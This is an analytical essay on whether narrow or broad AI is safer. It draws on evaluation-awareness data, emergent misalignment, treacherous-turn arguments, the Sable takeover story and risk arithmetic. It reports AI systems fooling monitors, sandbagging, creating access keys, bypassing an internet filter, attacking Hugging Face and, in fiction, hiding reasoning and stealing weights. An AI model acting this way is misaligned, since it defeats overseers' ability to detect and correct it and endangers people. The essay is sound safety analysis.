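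If a model behaved perfectly whenever it recognised a test and its behaviour otherwise stayed the same, a rise in awareness from 2 to 20.6 percent would cut its measured misbehaviour by about 19 percent. Awareness would have to reach 51 percent to cut it by half. So if the model recognises all kinds of tests equally often, a rise of this size couldn't produce the large improvements that Anthropic reports. But the scenarios most likely to elicit misbehaviour may also be the least realistic. If the model mainly recognises those, awareness could hide much more of its misbehaviour.

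Anthropic examined Mythos Preview's network and found that in about 29 percent of transcripts from the main behavioural tests, the model privately considered whether it was being tested. The company hadn't used this method on earlier models, so nobody can tell whether the figure had risen. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, reports that when Anthropic earlier tried suppressing Opus 4.6's awareness of being tested, some kinds of misbehaviour increased modestly, so that awareness was making the model look somewhat better than it was.

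Awareness of graders doesn't rise in every training run. Anthropic measured how often Mythos 5.1 reasoned about a grader that its instructions hadn't mentioned. At the start of reinforcement learning, it did so in most of the long coding exercises, and the rate then stayed fairly steady. In exercises meant to teach good conduct, the rate was about 5 percent by the end of training.

These figures for Mythos 5.1 count only what the model wrote down. OpenAI likewise measures Astra's "metagaming", its reasoning about how people grade, reward or monitor it, only in the model's written reasoning. Astra writes shorter and more compressed reasoning than Sol, which gives monitors less to read, and Futurum Group notes that Astra can deliberately underperform on tests in ways that monitors miss. Greater ability can also help a model hide what it does. When Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 a secret side task,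 the model succeeded without alerting the monitor in up to 22 percent of attempts. Mythos Preview had succeeded in 15 percent, against the weaker monitor that Anthropic used at the time.

### Separating ability from training

Newer models differ from older ones in training as well as ability. Anthropic tested several versions of Mythos Preview, and most of the serious incidents involved early ones. Anthropic attributes much of the final version's improvement to changes in training. These versions were presumably much closer to each other in ability than Opus 4.6 was to Mythos Preview, so the difference in their behavior is strong evidence that training matters. Anthropic also saw fewer reckless actions from Mythos 5.1, but attributed this partly to stronger controls on what the model could do.

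Separating the effect of breadth from that of peak skill is even harder. Each new model has improved at coding, mathematics, office work and science together, so no two models differ only in breadth. A proper experiment would compare two models with the same training in good conduct and the same peak skill, one of which had then been taught many more subjects. Nobody has published anything like this for leading models.

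Judgement matters most to people who think breadth makes AI safer, but it has improved less than some other abilities. METR reported, in findings that Anthropic published, that Mythos 5.1 did very well on a research task with clear and frequent feedback but remained below expert level on tasks that required judgement and open-ended reasoning. None of these models is fully superintelligent, so their record can't rule out that superhuman judgement would improve conduct, or that conduct would suddenly get worse. The August risk report lists among its limitations that abilities and inclinations might change suddenly as models grow.

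### Emergent misalignment

Training a model on one narrow task can change how it behaves on a wide range of other tasks. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of requests for coding help, each answered with code that had an undisclosed security flaw. Afterwards the model gave malicious advice on subjects unrelated to code, and it sometimes said that AI should enslave humans. About 20 percent of its answers to a selected set of questions were misaligned, compared with none of the original GPT-4o's.

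The researchers also trained a model on similar insecure code, but changed the requests so that the user asked for the flaws for a computer security class. This model didn't become broadly misaligned, so practice at writing insecure code was not enough to cause the change. GPT-4o seems to have learned something more general from the original examples, such as a disposition to harm the people it was supposed to help.

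Later work suggests that the effect is real but that developers can often reverse it. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) found that a few hundred examples of good behaviour were enough to restore a model's alignment. Anthropic has also produced misaligned models on purpose, in research on how cheating during training can lead to other misbehaviour. Anthropic found that small changes to its normal training didn't readily make a model coherently or subtly misaligned. But it used Claude Sonnet 4 models and warned that the finding might not apply to a model as capable as Mythos Preview.

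These experiments count partly against both sides of the dispute. GPT-4o's conduct became much worse even though it kept its broad knowledge of people and ethics, so the knowledge didn't protect its values. This fits the orthogonality thesis. But the way a model learned a task also affected its conduct in unrelated areas, whereas people who cite the thesis often imagine that engineers could add a skill without changing an AI's goals. If bad conduct can spread like this, good conduct may too, and broad training in honesty and care would then have a better chance of working than the thesis alone suggests.

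The finding also matters for narrow systems built from general models. A program that only predicts protein shapes has no other behavior that training could make worse. But retraining a general model to specialize in one task could change how it treats people in every other situation, and tests limited to that task wouldn't detect the change.

Anthropic found a milder case of bad behavior spreading from its ordinary training to other tasks. Some training exercises showed Mythos 5.1 a login screen without giving it a password, and so rewarded it for guessing common ones. In more extreme cases, models created new access keys to get past the screen. Anthropic then tested its models on other computer tasks that didn't have this fault. Every model tried to guess login details in every run, and in about 20 percent of runs Mythos 5.1 made more serious attempts to get around the limits of its environment.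 Anthropic has removed the faulty exercises from later training runs.

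## Whether failures come early and in view or late and hidden

Testers could see Anthropic's models guessing passwords, so the company could remove the exercises that rewarded it. Some people think partly superintelligent systems are safer for this reason. A system that is brilliant in one field but has poor judgement elsewhere will probably fail early, on a small scale and where people can see it. A fully superintelligent system with bad goals might behave perfectly until nobody could stop it.

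Suppose an AI that is superhuman at breaking into computers, but bad at understanding people, tries to get money to rent its own servers. It steals from a bank without leaving a technical trace, then spends the money so strangely that an accountant calls the police. The bank loses some money, and the developers learn what their AI was trying to do. If the AI had also understood people, it would have spent the money more carefully, and its developers might have learned nothing until it had far more power.

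In a 2017 essay on mistaken predictions about AI, the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that milder machines will come before any dangerous one. He compares many forecasts of superintelligence to Hollywood films in which only one technology changes. In *Blade Runner*, for example, a detective uses a coin-operated pay phone to call a robot that is almost indistinguishable from a human. Brooks expects any evil superintelligence to be preceded by somewhat less intelligent and less belligerent machines, and those by "really grumpy", annoying and merely unpleasant ones. He expects people to adjust both the machines and the world along the way, which he accepts may be difficult, but he doesn't expect a sudden shock.

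Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy quote a similar prediction from the AI researcher Rohin Shah, who expects smaller AI failures to come before any that cause extinction. He cites the precedent of fairness, which became a large research field after someone noticed that AI systems were unfair. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy reply that nobody knows how fast AI will improve or how it will fail, so people should prepare for the worst. That is a good reason to prepare, but it doesn't show that the smaller failures won't come first.

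An early failure is also more likely if there are many AI systems. Suppose 20 systems have bad goals, and each has a 10 percent chance of overestimating its strength and acting too soon. If their errors are independent, there is an 88 percent chance that at least one reveals its goals by doing so. Twenty copies of one model would offer much less protection, because they would tend to make the same judgement.

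### The treacherous turn

In *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from his 2014 book, Bostrom describes a scenario in which years of correcting small failures mislead people. Driverless trucks crash and military drones fire at civilians. Investigators blame the AI's poor judgement, so developers build systems with more common sense, and there are fewer accidents. People conclude from good data that smarter AI is safer. A research team then tests a much more general AI in a closed environment, where it behaves better as its intelligence grows. The team releases it, with disastrous results.

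Bostrom calls it a "treacherous turn" when an AI cooperates while it is weak, then acts on its own goals without warning once it is strong enough. He writes that "when dumb, smarter is safer; yet when smart, smarter is more dangerous". The AI's goals needn't change, because, as Carlsmith argued, an AI that expects a takeover attempt to fail has reason to wait. LessWrong's *Treacherous Turn* adds that a weak AI may also get more of what it wants by cooperating, until it is able to take it.

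Brooks's sequence assumes that a machine with bad goals will be unpleasant before it is dangerous. But if people correct belligerent machines, an AI that understands this has a reason to be pleasant. The people in Bostrom's story do adjust along the way, as Brooks predicts, and the adjustments make them more confident in a system whose goals they have never tested.

In one of two less obvious versions Bostrom describes, an AI doesn't mind being shut down because it expects its makers to give its successor a similar goal. It malfunctions in a way that makes the engineers think they have learned something important, so they trust the next system more. If that is possible, even an early and visible failure could mislead the people who study it.

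In the other version, the AI at first has no plan to harm anyone, so even a perfect lie detector would not find one. Its goal is to make a project's sponsor happy, and the only way it knows to do this is to give helpful answers and earn money. Eventually it becomes intelligent enough to realise that putting electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain would work better.

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, argued in 2016 that a system with limited resources would find it much easier to acquire human values than to fake them, because lies soon become complicated to maintain. A system that tried to fake them would slip up while it was still weak, an outcome known on LessWrong as a "sordid stumble". His argument is strongest for an AI that understands people poorly, since it would have trouble predicting what a decent assistant would do in every situation. A fully superintelligent system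 could predict this much more easily. It might also need few lies, because it could do honest work for years and conceal only its reason for doing it.

The dispute is partly about whether good behaviour in weak systems is evidence about strong ones. In an online discussion of *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, one participant argues that gradual progress doesn't remove the need to generalise from AI that can't take over to AI that can. Another replies that the two situations may be alike in the ways that matter, just as a machine built in America usually works in Australia. The reply holds for behaviour that comes from an AI's values, but not for behaviour that depends on the AI being too weak to do anything else, and a test could give the same result in both cases.

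### How many harmful acts people miss

Suppose people have the same chance, *d*, of noticing each of an AI's harmful acts, independently of the others. The chance that they miss all of the first *n* acts is (1 − *d*)<sup>*n*</sup>, and the first act they notice is, on average, number 1/*d*. For the last column of the table, suppose also that one harmful act in a hundred is a catastrophe from which nobody recovers.

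| Chance of noticing each act (*d*) | First act noticed, on average | Chance of missing the first ten | Chance of a warning before a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2nd | 0.1% | 98% |
| 0.1 | 10th | 35% | 91% |
| 0.01 | 100th | 90% | 50% |

People can get a warning in time without noticing most harmful acts. If they notice one in ten, and one in a hundred is catastrophic, they will probably notice one before the catastrophe. The warning becomes unreliable when *d*, the share of harmful acts they notice, falls to about the share that are catastrophic. Greater breadth can bring the two shares closer together, because a broader system can hide more of what it does and do more damage with each act.

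A constant *d* is a reasonable assumption for careless mistakes, but much less so for a system that plans. Such a system would choose the acts people were least likely to notice and avoid harmful acts that gained it little. In a treacherous turn, the only harmful act may be the catastrophe itself.

### "A Climb to Armageddon?"

If later failures are worse than early ones, safety work that only delays failure could do harm. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne illustrate this in *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?* with a rock climber who is certain to fall. She is four feet up and asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk would help her climb higher but wouldn't prevent the fall, so she could die instead of breaking a few bones.

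Their argument about AI has four premises:

1. **Certain failure:** AI will have a serious safety failure at some point. They suggest counting only events directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. **Getting worse:** The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the world to be.
3. **Comparison:** We should expect AI to be more powerful at its first failure if we adopt safety measures than if we don't.
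4. **Common decency:** We shouldn't do something if we expect it to make things worse.

It follows that we shouldn't adopt the safety measures. The argument doesn't apply to sterilising surgical instruments, because sterile instruments don't later become more dangerous. Cappelen and colleagues present their conclusion as a puzzle and ask anyone who finds it repugnant to say which premise is false.

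If a savant with bad goals gains common sense but keeps those goals, it might make fewer clumsy mistakes and have more power by the time people discover its goals. But if better judgement also improves its goals, it might never fail in this way, and the first premise would be false.

The response that Cappelen and colleagues call "optimism" denies the first premise. Safety has to improve faster than danger grows, because measures that only make disasters rarer also make them come later. The paper gives three reasons to doubt that safety can improve that fast. First, safety measures depend on fallible people and devices, which limits their reliability. Second, safety, unlike destruction, requires precision, and hitting the inner tenth of a bullseye can be more than ten times as hard as hitting the whole bullseye. Third, if AI strengthens both protection and attack, the balance between them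 will fluctuate, and a single day on which attack is stronger could be enough for a disaster.

These are good reasons to think perfect safety is hard, but they don't make failure certain. Even a small chance of a late failure, though, can outweigh the benefit of preventing an early one if the damage grows quickly. Suppose an early failure would kill 10,000 people and a late one 10 million. Safety work prevents the early failure and has a chance *q* of preventing the late one. Expected deaths are then (1 − *q*) × 10 million, which is lower than 10,000 only if *q* is above 99.9 percent.

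But this calculation assumes that an early failure would prevent the late one. If people carry on as before, they will suffer both. Let *r* be the chance that the early failure leads people to prevent the late one. Without safety work, the expected number of deaths is 10,000 + (1 − *r*) × 10 million. Safety work makes things worse only if *r* is greater than *q* by more than 0.001, which means the early failure would have to be more likely than the safety work to lead people to prevent the late one.

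Cappelen and colleagues call several objections of this kind "holism" because the objections depend on more than the first failure. In their example, a terrorist plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000. You can save only the village. If you do, the first attack will kill 30,000 people instead of 2,000, but saving the village is obviously right. Cappelen and colleagues class holism as a denial of the comparison premise, but in this example the getting-worse premise seems to be the false one, because saving the village makes the first failure larger and the world better.

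The paper answers that a later AI disaster is not certain, since a superintelligence might ignore people as people mostly ignore ants. It adds that earlier accidents might delay the disaster, because an AI industry that seems safe attracts more money and moves faster. Both points are fair, but the second shows only that *r* could be above zero, while the argument against safety work needs *r* to be higher than *q*.

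Another holist objection is that people learn from failures, and may learn more from a large one. Cappelen and colleagues reply that if chalk is a bad idea on one climb, it is a bad idea on every climb. This reply is weak because someone who learns from a fall might climb differently or give up climbing. Cappelen and colleagues admit they cannot decisively answer someone who expects one severe failure to end the climbing for good, though they find that hope naive. They are also unconvinced that the benefits of AI could outweigh a final catastrophe, since a machine that could cure cancer could also make a horrific virus.

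"Mitigation" means limiting the damage from a failure that is assumed to be certain, like a safety net below the climber. According to the paper, damage control has the same weaknesses as prevention and can't bring back the dead. It might also make the timing of failures more variable, which increases the expected damage if damage grows at an accelerating rate the later a failure comes. For example, if damage equals the square of the number of years before failure, a failure in year 10 does 100 units of damage, while an even chance of failure in year 5 or year 15 leads to an average of 125.

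The paper concedes that handles fixed to the rock would make a fall less likely and also give the climber something to grab on the way down, so a fall from higher up might do less harm. Limits on which computers an agent can reach could work the same way, since they prevent some failures and contain others.

### Sable

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares tell a story about an AI called Sable that hides its intentions long before it is superintelligent. The story isn't a prediction, according to *Resources for Part II* on the book's website. Another page there, *Do you see alignment as all-or-nothing?*, explains that they chose an AI not far beyond human level partly to show that an AI needn't rapidly become superintelligent to be extremely dangerous.

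SuperSummary's study guide to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* describes a fictional scenario in which a company runs an AI called Sable overnight on 200,000 chips to work on mathematical problems. Sable's reasoning changes into a form that the company's monitoring systems can't interpret. It proves some modest theorems but avoids proving the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem, because a proof would attract attention. It also repeats certain thoughts so that the next round of training will build them into later copies. The engineers are pleased with the results and release Sable to customers.

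Copies of Sable then steal its weights and run a secret version on 2,000 chips. This version can't safely improve itself, because more training might change its goals and it isn't intelligent enough to redesign itself by hand. Instead it builds an obedient specialist AI that is better than Sable at biomedicine and uses it to design a virus that causes cancer. Within six months of the outbreak, a tenth of humanity is dead and the survivors depend on another version of Sable for treatment. Sable becomes superintelligent only about three years after its first overnight run.

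In this story, the first failure the public sees is a pandemic, which people don't recognise as an AI failure. The police arrest a researcher, and his records show his AI model repeatedly warned him against the work. If events like these are possible, people can't rely on partly superintelligent systems to provide a survivable warning.

But Sable has a wider range of abilities than a typical savant. It is good at deception, hacking, strategy and managing people, and it gets the expertise it lacks from a specialist. An AI that could deceive its testers but planned badly would be more likely to reveal itself. The story therefore suggests that moderate ability across many fields could be enough to hide a failure. It doesn't show how likely this is, and Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that any one path becomes improbable after a few plausible choices. Lawfare's review of the book lists three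 questions that the book's argument leaves open, including what will happen before the first superhuman AI.

### Whether people act on warnings

According to *Book Review*, a review of the same book on the blog Astral Codex Ten, many AI safety researchers are counting on clearer warnings. They hope to understand the threat better and win more public support once truly dangerous AI is close, and then decide what to do.

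People could draw the wrong lesson even from a clear warning. *Will there be warning shots?*, also on the book's website, argues that any disaster people survive will almost certainly come from an AI much weaker than a superintelligence. If a terrorist used AI to make a bioweapon, companies could say they needed to build a better AI quickly for defence. If the terrorist had tricked the model into helping, the companies could say a more intelligent model would have seen through the trick. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* examines possible pandemics, military incidents and cyberattacks, and finds it quite plausible that no warning will produce an appropriate response.

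People may also see a warning and not know what it means. *Won't there be early warnings researchers can use to identify problems?* cites Titan, a tourist submersible with sensors that measured strain in its hull. In July 2022, passengers heard a loud bang and the sensor readings changed permanently. The company made several more deep dives without trouble, but in June 2023 the hull imploded, killing everyone aboard. By contrast, after a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1, NASA engineers understood the spacecraft well enough to identify the probable causes and fix them.

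AI developers are somewhere between the two. OpenAI traced much of the Hugging Face attack to its training. It can't yet explain GPT-6.1 Astra's behaviour, but it plans to correct it in later versions through further training. The book's website criticises this kind of remedy because retraining can make bad behaviour rare without revealing or removing its cause.

In 2026, developers responded to warning signs about AI by pausing some of their work, whereas in August 2025 the same website had described humanity's response as "a collective shrug". After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026) and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August (OpenAI, *Path to Astra*, 2026). Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that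 it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training exercises for several weeks.

These corrections weren't enough. On 20 September, an agent in an OpenAI training run got past a filter on its internet access and consulted an outside chatbot, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI stopped that run and announced a broader pause in training its most capable models. The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites, and reported that OpenAI would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards.

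The pauses support Brooks's claim that people will adjust as problems appear, and they suggest that *r*, the chance that an early failure leads people to prevent a later one, is above zero. But the companies themselves decided what to pause and when to resume, and the September failure came about three weeks after OpenAI resumed its largest run. OpenAI also took a week after the Hugging Face attack ended to find that its agents were probably responsible, and it would presumably have taken longer if they had been trying to hide from the company.

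## Whether to stop at narrow systems or move quickly past the uneven stage

Pauses give developers time to fix faults, but they don't settle what kind of AI to build afterwards. Someone who thinks full superintelligence is the greater danger has a reason to stop at narrow systems, while someone more afraid of uneven AI, with superhuman skills and poor judgement, may want to get past that stage as fast as possible. Developers could also keep building more capable AI but try to ensure that it gains good judgement before the most dangerous skills.

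### What the narrow proposals would limit

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, proposed "comprehensive AI services" as an alternative to a single general agent. People would use many separate systems, each with a bounded task such as translating a document, driving a car or proving a theorem. Drexler uses "comprehensive" to mean what "general" means in AGI, so together the services could do anything a general AI could do, including develop new services.

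Developers could keep systems narrow by limiting the information a system receives, its size, what it remembers from one job to the next, and the tasks it trains on. They could also keep the systems that develop AI separate from the products, and have independently built systems check each other's work. A system with a narrow job could still know a great deal. A translation system does better if it understands the world its documents describe, and that knowledge doesn't widen its job.

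Self-driving cars already work partly like this. As Drexler describes it, a car that learned only from its own driving would fall behind, so the manufacturer collects experience from the whole fleet, trains an update centrally and tests it before release, rather than having each car improve itself.

In Carlsmith's version of specialisation, agents have limited skills but still make plans and understand their situation. Developers might also give agents only short-term goals. An agent whose goal covers only today has little to gain from a deception that would help it next year, though a very capable one could still do a lot of harm today.

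The physicist Anthony Aguirre thinks the worst danger comes from systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. In *Engineering the future*, a chapter of his *Keep the Future Human*, he proposes forbidding that combination but allowing "Tool AI" that lacks at least one of the three. AlphaGo, for example, is highly capable but narrow, and a general "oracle" can be very intelligent if it only answers questions. He compares tools to a chainsaw and the forbidden systems to a pet tiger, and he doesn't claim that every tool is safe.

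To enforce this, Aguirre would make developers of systems with all three properties liable for any harm those systems cause, even if no one was careless. He would also have governments cap the computing that goes into a model, initially at 10<sup>27</sup> arithmetic operations. He thinks an expert virology system should probably face stricter rules than other tools, even if it is narrow and passive. That is sensible, given how much a human user could add to it.

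Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, has a similar plan. *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (Suleyman, 2025) describes systems that "tend towards the domain specific", with real limits on their autonomy. His main example is medicine, where Microsoft's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, solved 85 percent of a set of very difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, while human doctors solved about 20 percent at best. He expects a series of such systems to be easier to align and contain than one that beats humans at everything.

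But Suleyman also wants everyone to have an AI companion that helps them learn, act, be productive and feel supported. Such a companion would need broad knowledge and a good understanding of people, so his plan depends more on limiting autonomy than on limiting breadth. He later argued that developers must be able to restrict what an AI can do before they try to align it, according to NDTV Profit's *You Can’t Steer Something You Can’t Control* (2026).

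| Proposal | What it limits | What can stay broad |
|---|---|---|
| Drexler | The job of each system | Each system's knowledge, and the services as a group |
| Carlsmith | The skills of each agent | Its planning and its understanding of its situation |
| Aguirre | The combination of autonomy, generality and intelligence | Systems that are weak or passive |
| Suleyman | Autonomy and, for most systems, the domain | The AI companion |

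### Whether narrow systems would stay narrow

Drexler thought companies would have little reason to build general agents, because customers want a car driven or a theorem proved, and separate services can supply both. Carlsmith lists reasons to doubt this. A factory that changes its product doesn't want to buy new robots each time. One assistant that handles email, appointments and travel is easier to work with than three that have to coordinate. People carry a phone even though its torch and camera are worse than the best specialised ones. Aguirre adds that a general AI could replace a worker, and companies will pay far more for that than for a tool that makes the worker faster.

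Microsoft's plan shows how strong these incentives are. Albergotti (2025), in *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge*, reports that the company would put human control ahead of maximum capability. But Axios (2025), in *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push*, interprets the same announcement as a sign that Microsoft wants to catch up in the race to build AGI. Suleyman acknowledges a collective action problem, in which companies with less safe models may be able to develop them faster and let them operate more freely.

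The way developers train AI also favours generality. The leading models of 2026 learn coding, science and office work together, and some of their most dangerous skills seem to come from their general ability. Carlsmith argued in 2021 that training a system broadly and specialising it afterwards may be the best method for jobs such as designing a railway system or running a company, which provide too few examples to learn from directly. In 2019, Drexler had instead expected broad systems to consist of well-focused parts. He found it implausible that training a single system on everything would be the best way to get both witty conversation and skilful driving, since AI at the time had trouble transferring what it learned even between similar games.

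Narrow training still works very well where data are plentiful and answers are easy to check, as in predicting protein shapes. Elsewhere, the best specialist may be a general model assigned to a narrow job. Such a model may keep its other abilities, and someone can give it a different job. Drexler's methods for limiting what a system knows and remembers would help, but they would reduce performance somewhat, and a competitor might not accept that.

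Even truly narrow systems can together form a broad agent. Carlsmith imagines automating a chief executive's work with four of them. One proposes plans, another predicts how much money each plan will make, a third predicts whether a panel of human judges would find it legal and ethical, and a fourth divides the chosen plan into tasks for other systems. None of the four pursues profit on its own, but together they plan as a profit-seeking agent would. If the third system predicts the panel's judgments badly, the group will pursue profit in ways no human approved.

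Drexler accepts much of this. He writes that there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents, and that connected services might start to behave like an agent without anyone intending it. He also thinks advanced services would make AGI easier to build, so somebody probably will build it unless others prevent them. He hopes people will have superintelligent help with security and AI control by then.

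Aguirre wants people to combine narrow systems, as long as humans stay in control of the whole. In Carlsmith's example, a human could do the third system's job and reject unethical plans. This helps only if the human can really affect what happens. A manager who approves 500 plans a day without reading them provides no check, while one who reads them will delay the company more and more as the other parts get faster. Aguirre holds any remaining autonomy to a higher standard, requiring a numerical probability of failure and a good reason to believe it. Engineers can currently provide such proof only for quite short programs and simple properties.

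Proposals to stop at narrow systems would do more to prevent takeover than to prevent misuse, because a person who wants to make a weapon can supply the goal, the planning and the missing skills. They reduce the risk of takeover mainly by keeping AI from acting on its own. Aguirre accepts an oracle with very broad knowledge, while Carlsmith worries about a narrow hacking agent that can copy itself. If developers can enforce only one limit, limiting autonomy looks better than limiting breadth.

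### The arithmetic of haste

If nobody can keep AI narrow for long, it may seem better to hurry. Each year of powerful AI with poor judgement carries some risk of catastrophe, and a slower pace means more of those years. An online post from 2025, which an inventor wrote with Anthropic's Claude, calls for a rapid move to "Superwisdom", arguing that slowing down prolongs the period of power without wisdom.

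Suppose the slow path through the uneven stage takes ten years, with a 2 percent risk of catastrophe each year. The chance of a catastrophe along the way is 1 − 0.98<sup>10</sup>, or about 18 percent. Getting through the same stage in one year would be safer only if that year's risk were below about 18 percent, roughly nine times the yearly risk on the slow path.

These figures leave out what happens when the fully superintelligent system arrives. Hurrying gives people less time to make sure that the system has good goals, so its arrival may be riskier. The table adds an invented figure for this risk.

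| Path | Risk during the uneven stage | Risk from the final system | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten years at 2% a year | 18% | 5% | 22% |
| One year at 10% | 10% | 5% | 15% |
| One year at 10% | 10% | 20% | 28% |
| One year at 25% | 25% | 20% | 40% |

If the final step carries a 5 percent risk after ten years of preparation, the faster path in the second and third rows is safer only while the risk of its own final step is below about 14 percent. The case for haste therefore depends on an assumption missing from the first calculation, that a fully superintelligent system will probably be good even if built in a hurry.

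The post defends that claim by arguing that an AI that can improve itself must be able to tell improvements from damage, and that this ability amounts to wisdom. But an AI can tell that a change has made it faster or more accurate without knowing what is worth doing. Like Häggström's paperclip maker, it would judge any new goal by the goals it already has. The post also favors an AI trained without human writing, as AlphaGo Zero learned Go without human games. That would remove one of the few practical reasons to expect broad ability and decent values to go together.

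A constant yearly risk is also unrealistic. Suppose the risk starts at 2 percent and falls by a fifth each year, because people use the time to secure computers, screen DNA orders and learn how models fail. The ten-year total is then about 9 percent, slightly less than one hurried year at 10 percent. If the risk instead rises by a fifth each year, because dangerous tools keep spreading and improving, the total is about 42 percent. Whether delay helps depends much more on what people do with the time than on how long they take. A slowdown resembles the first case if it holds dangerous abilities back while defences improve, and the second if careful developers stop but others continue.

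The arrival of a wise superintelligence wouldn't by itself end the uneven stage. Savants and the people who misuse them would still exist, so the new system would have to find and stop them. The post acknowledges this and predicts that the AI will "neutralize threats" from humans and less sophisticated systems. An AI that can do that everywhere already has the kind of power that people fear in a takeover, and people would have to trust its goals completely.

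### Bostrom's argument for speed

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) now makes a more careful case for moving quickly, one that doesn't depend on AI becoming wise. He compares building superintelligence to "undergoing risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal". The condition is ageing and disease, which will kill everyone now alive unless something changes. He argues that even a high chance of catastrophe is often worth accepting if we consider only the interests of people who already exist.

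An invented example shows how high that chance can be. Suppose people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence, and would have 1,400 years with a superintelligence that cured ageing. Even if it had a 97 percent chance of killing everyone at once, the average would rise slightly, to 42 years (3 percent of 1,400). But few people would agree to an operation on those terms. In an average, one person's extra thousand years can fully offset the early deaths of many others, and people usually value their next 40 years more than 40 years in the distant future. Bostrom's more complicated models allow for some of this, and for progress in safety.

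The same approach can support a delay. About 60 million of the world's roughly 8 billion people die each year. Even if superintelligence would prevent all of these deaths from the day it arrived, a year's delay would mean the deaths of about 0.75 percent of the people now alive. If the delay lowered the chance that superintelligence kills everyone by more than about 0.75 percentage points, and added no other risk, people now alive would gain from waiting. A year of good safety research could plausibly do that while the risk is high, but once the risk is very low, another year can't reduce it enough to justify the deaths.

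For many of the parameter values Bostrom tries, the best plan is to reach AGI quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment, because safety researchers could study the real system during the pause. He warns that a badly implemented pause could do more harm than good. The plan also depends on the finished system being reasonably safe during the pause, and some systems are dangerous before deployment. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, and most of them were using an unreleased model.

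The calculation also ignores people who haven't been born. Bostrom warns at the start of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that he set aside how to minimise the risk to humanity's whole future, and that the best date overall depends on factors he doesn't cover. If future generations matter nearly as much as people alive now, extinction is far worse than 8 billion early deaths, and a much smaller reduction in risk would justify a longer delay. In an online discussion of the paper, a critic predicted that people would quote its technical result to support a vague sense that acceleration is good. Someone replied that concern for existing people may not be the right view overall, but defended studying it as one part of a more plausible view.

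Häggström, who answered Müller and Cannon on orthogonality, goes further in *Full speed ahead*. He calls accelerating AI "abhorrent" in the present circumstances and criticises Bostrom and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, for papers that he thinks argue for it.

Humanity also won't make this decision as a whole. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* finds that a risk of a few percent can easily be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish people who mainly want to survive should accept even more risk. It also concludes that sharing safety techniques may not always reduce the danger. Suppose a company will launch its system only if the risk of catastrophe is below 10 percent, and the risk is currently 15 percent. If a rival shares a technique that cuts the risk to 9 percent, the company launches, and the world faces a 9 percent risk that it would otherwise have avoided for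 the time being.

### Judgement before dangerous skills

Two AI systems with the same average ability can have very different strengths and weaknesses. Both policies leave this out because they rest on the assumption that AI progress follows a single path, on which people can only stop, slow down or hurry. Morris and colleagues warned in 2023 against an AI that learns chemical engineering before ethical reasoning, and developers could try to make sure that ethical reasoning comes first.

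Current training tends to produce the dangerous order. A computer can check within seconds whether a program runs or an attack on a server works, so developers can reward a model millions of times for getting these right. Nobody can check so quickly whether advice was wise, because the results may take years to appear and experts may still disagree about them. METR's finding that Mythos 5.1 was weaker where a task called for judgement fits this pattern.

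Developers could hold back the dangerous skills instead. Limiting the information that goes into a system, as Drexler suggests, might for example keep detailed virology out of a general assistant. It is easier to block most users from a skill the model has already learned, as Anthropic does, but that doesn't stop the model from using the skill on its own initiative.

Giving an AI good judgement before the ability to hack is safe only if developers teach it to care about the right things as well as to reason about them, because better judgement would make an AI with bad goals more dangerous. This order would also let developers test what the AI cares about before it can break into computers, when a mistake would be easier to survive.

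### Humble and cautious AI

An AI may not need superhuman wisdom to behave safely. Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Humble Superintelligence*, proposes three dispositions that designers could aim for directly:

- A humble AI takes seriously the chance that it is wrong, even when it disagrees with people who know much less.
- A cautious AI avoids disruptive acts that it thinks are for the best, or tries them on a small scale and waits to see what happens.
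- A multilateral AI seeks the support of people, and of AI systems with different designs and goals, before it acts.

The philosopher Schwitzgebel compares a humble AI to a professor who teaches Kant. The professor could win any argument with a first-year student but can still admit that the student may be right on some point. Imagining an equally expert philosopher who disagrees helps the professor stay humble. A superintelligent AI could likewise imagine another superintelligence with the opposite view.

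Caution matters most when any one of many agents can act alone, because an act that 99 percent of them consider a mistake still happens if the other 1 percent go ahead. Suppose each of 100 powerful AI systems has a 1 percent chance of wrongly deciding that some drastic step is good for the world. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one takes the step is 63 percent. If a system needed most of the others to agree, the chance would be close to zero. As with early warnings, this requirement would give much less protection if the systems were copies of one model.

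Consultation can also fail if an AI asks the wrong advisers, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face did when they consulted one another. A multilateral AI must seek approval from people with the authority to give it, and must not choose advisers because they will say yes.

Schwitzgebel also finds support for restraint in Edmund Burke's preference for gradual change and in Daoism. He imagines a Daoist superintelligence that values humans much as a nature lover values wild animals and leaves them alone. Jared Harris replied in the comments that such an AI might protect natural beauty against human wishes, or manage people so subtly that they thought they were deciding for themselves. Schwitzgebel was inclined to agree. People usually leave wild animals alone only until someone wants the land, so this attitude is a poor basis for human safety.

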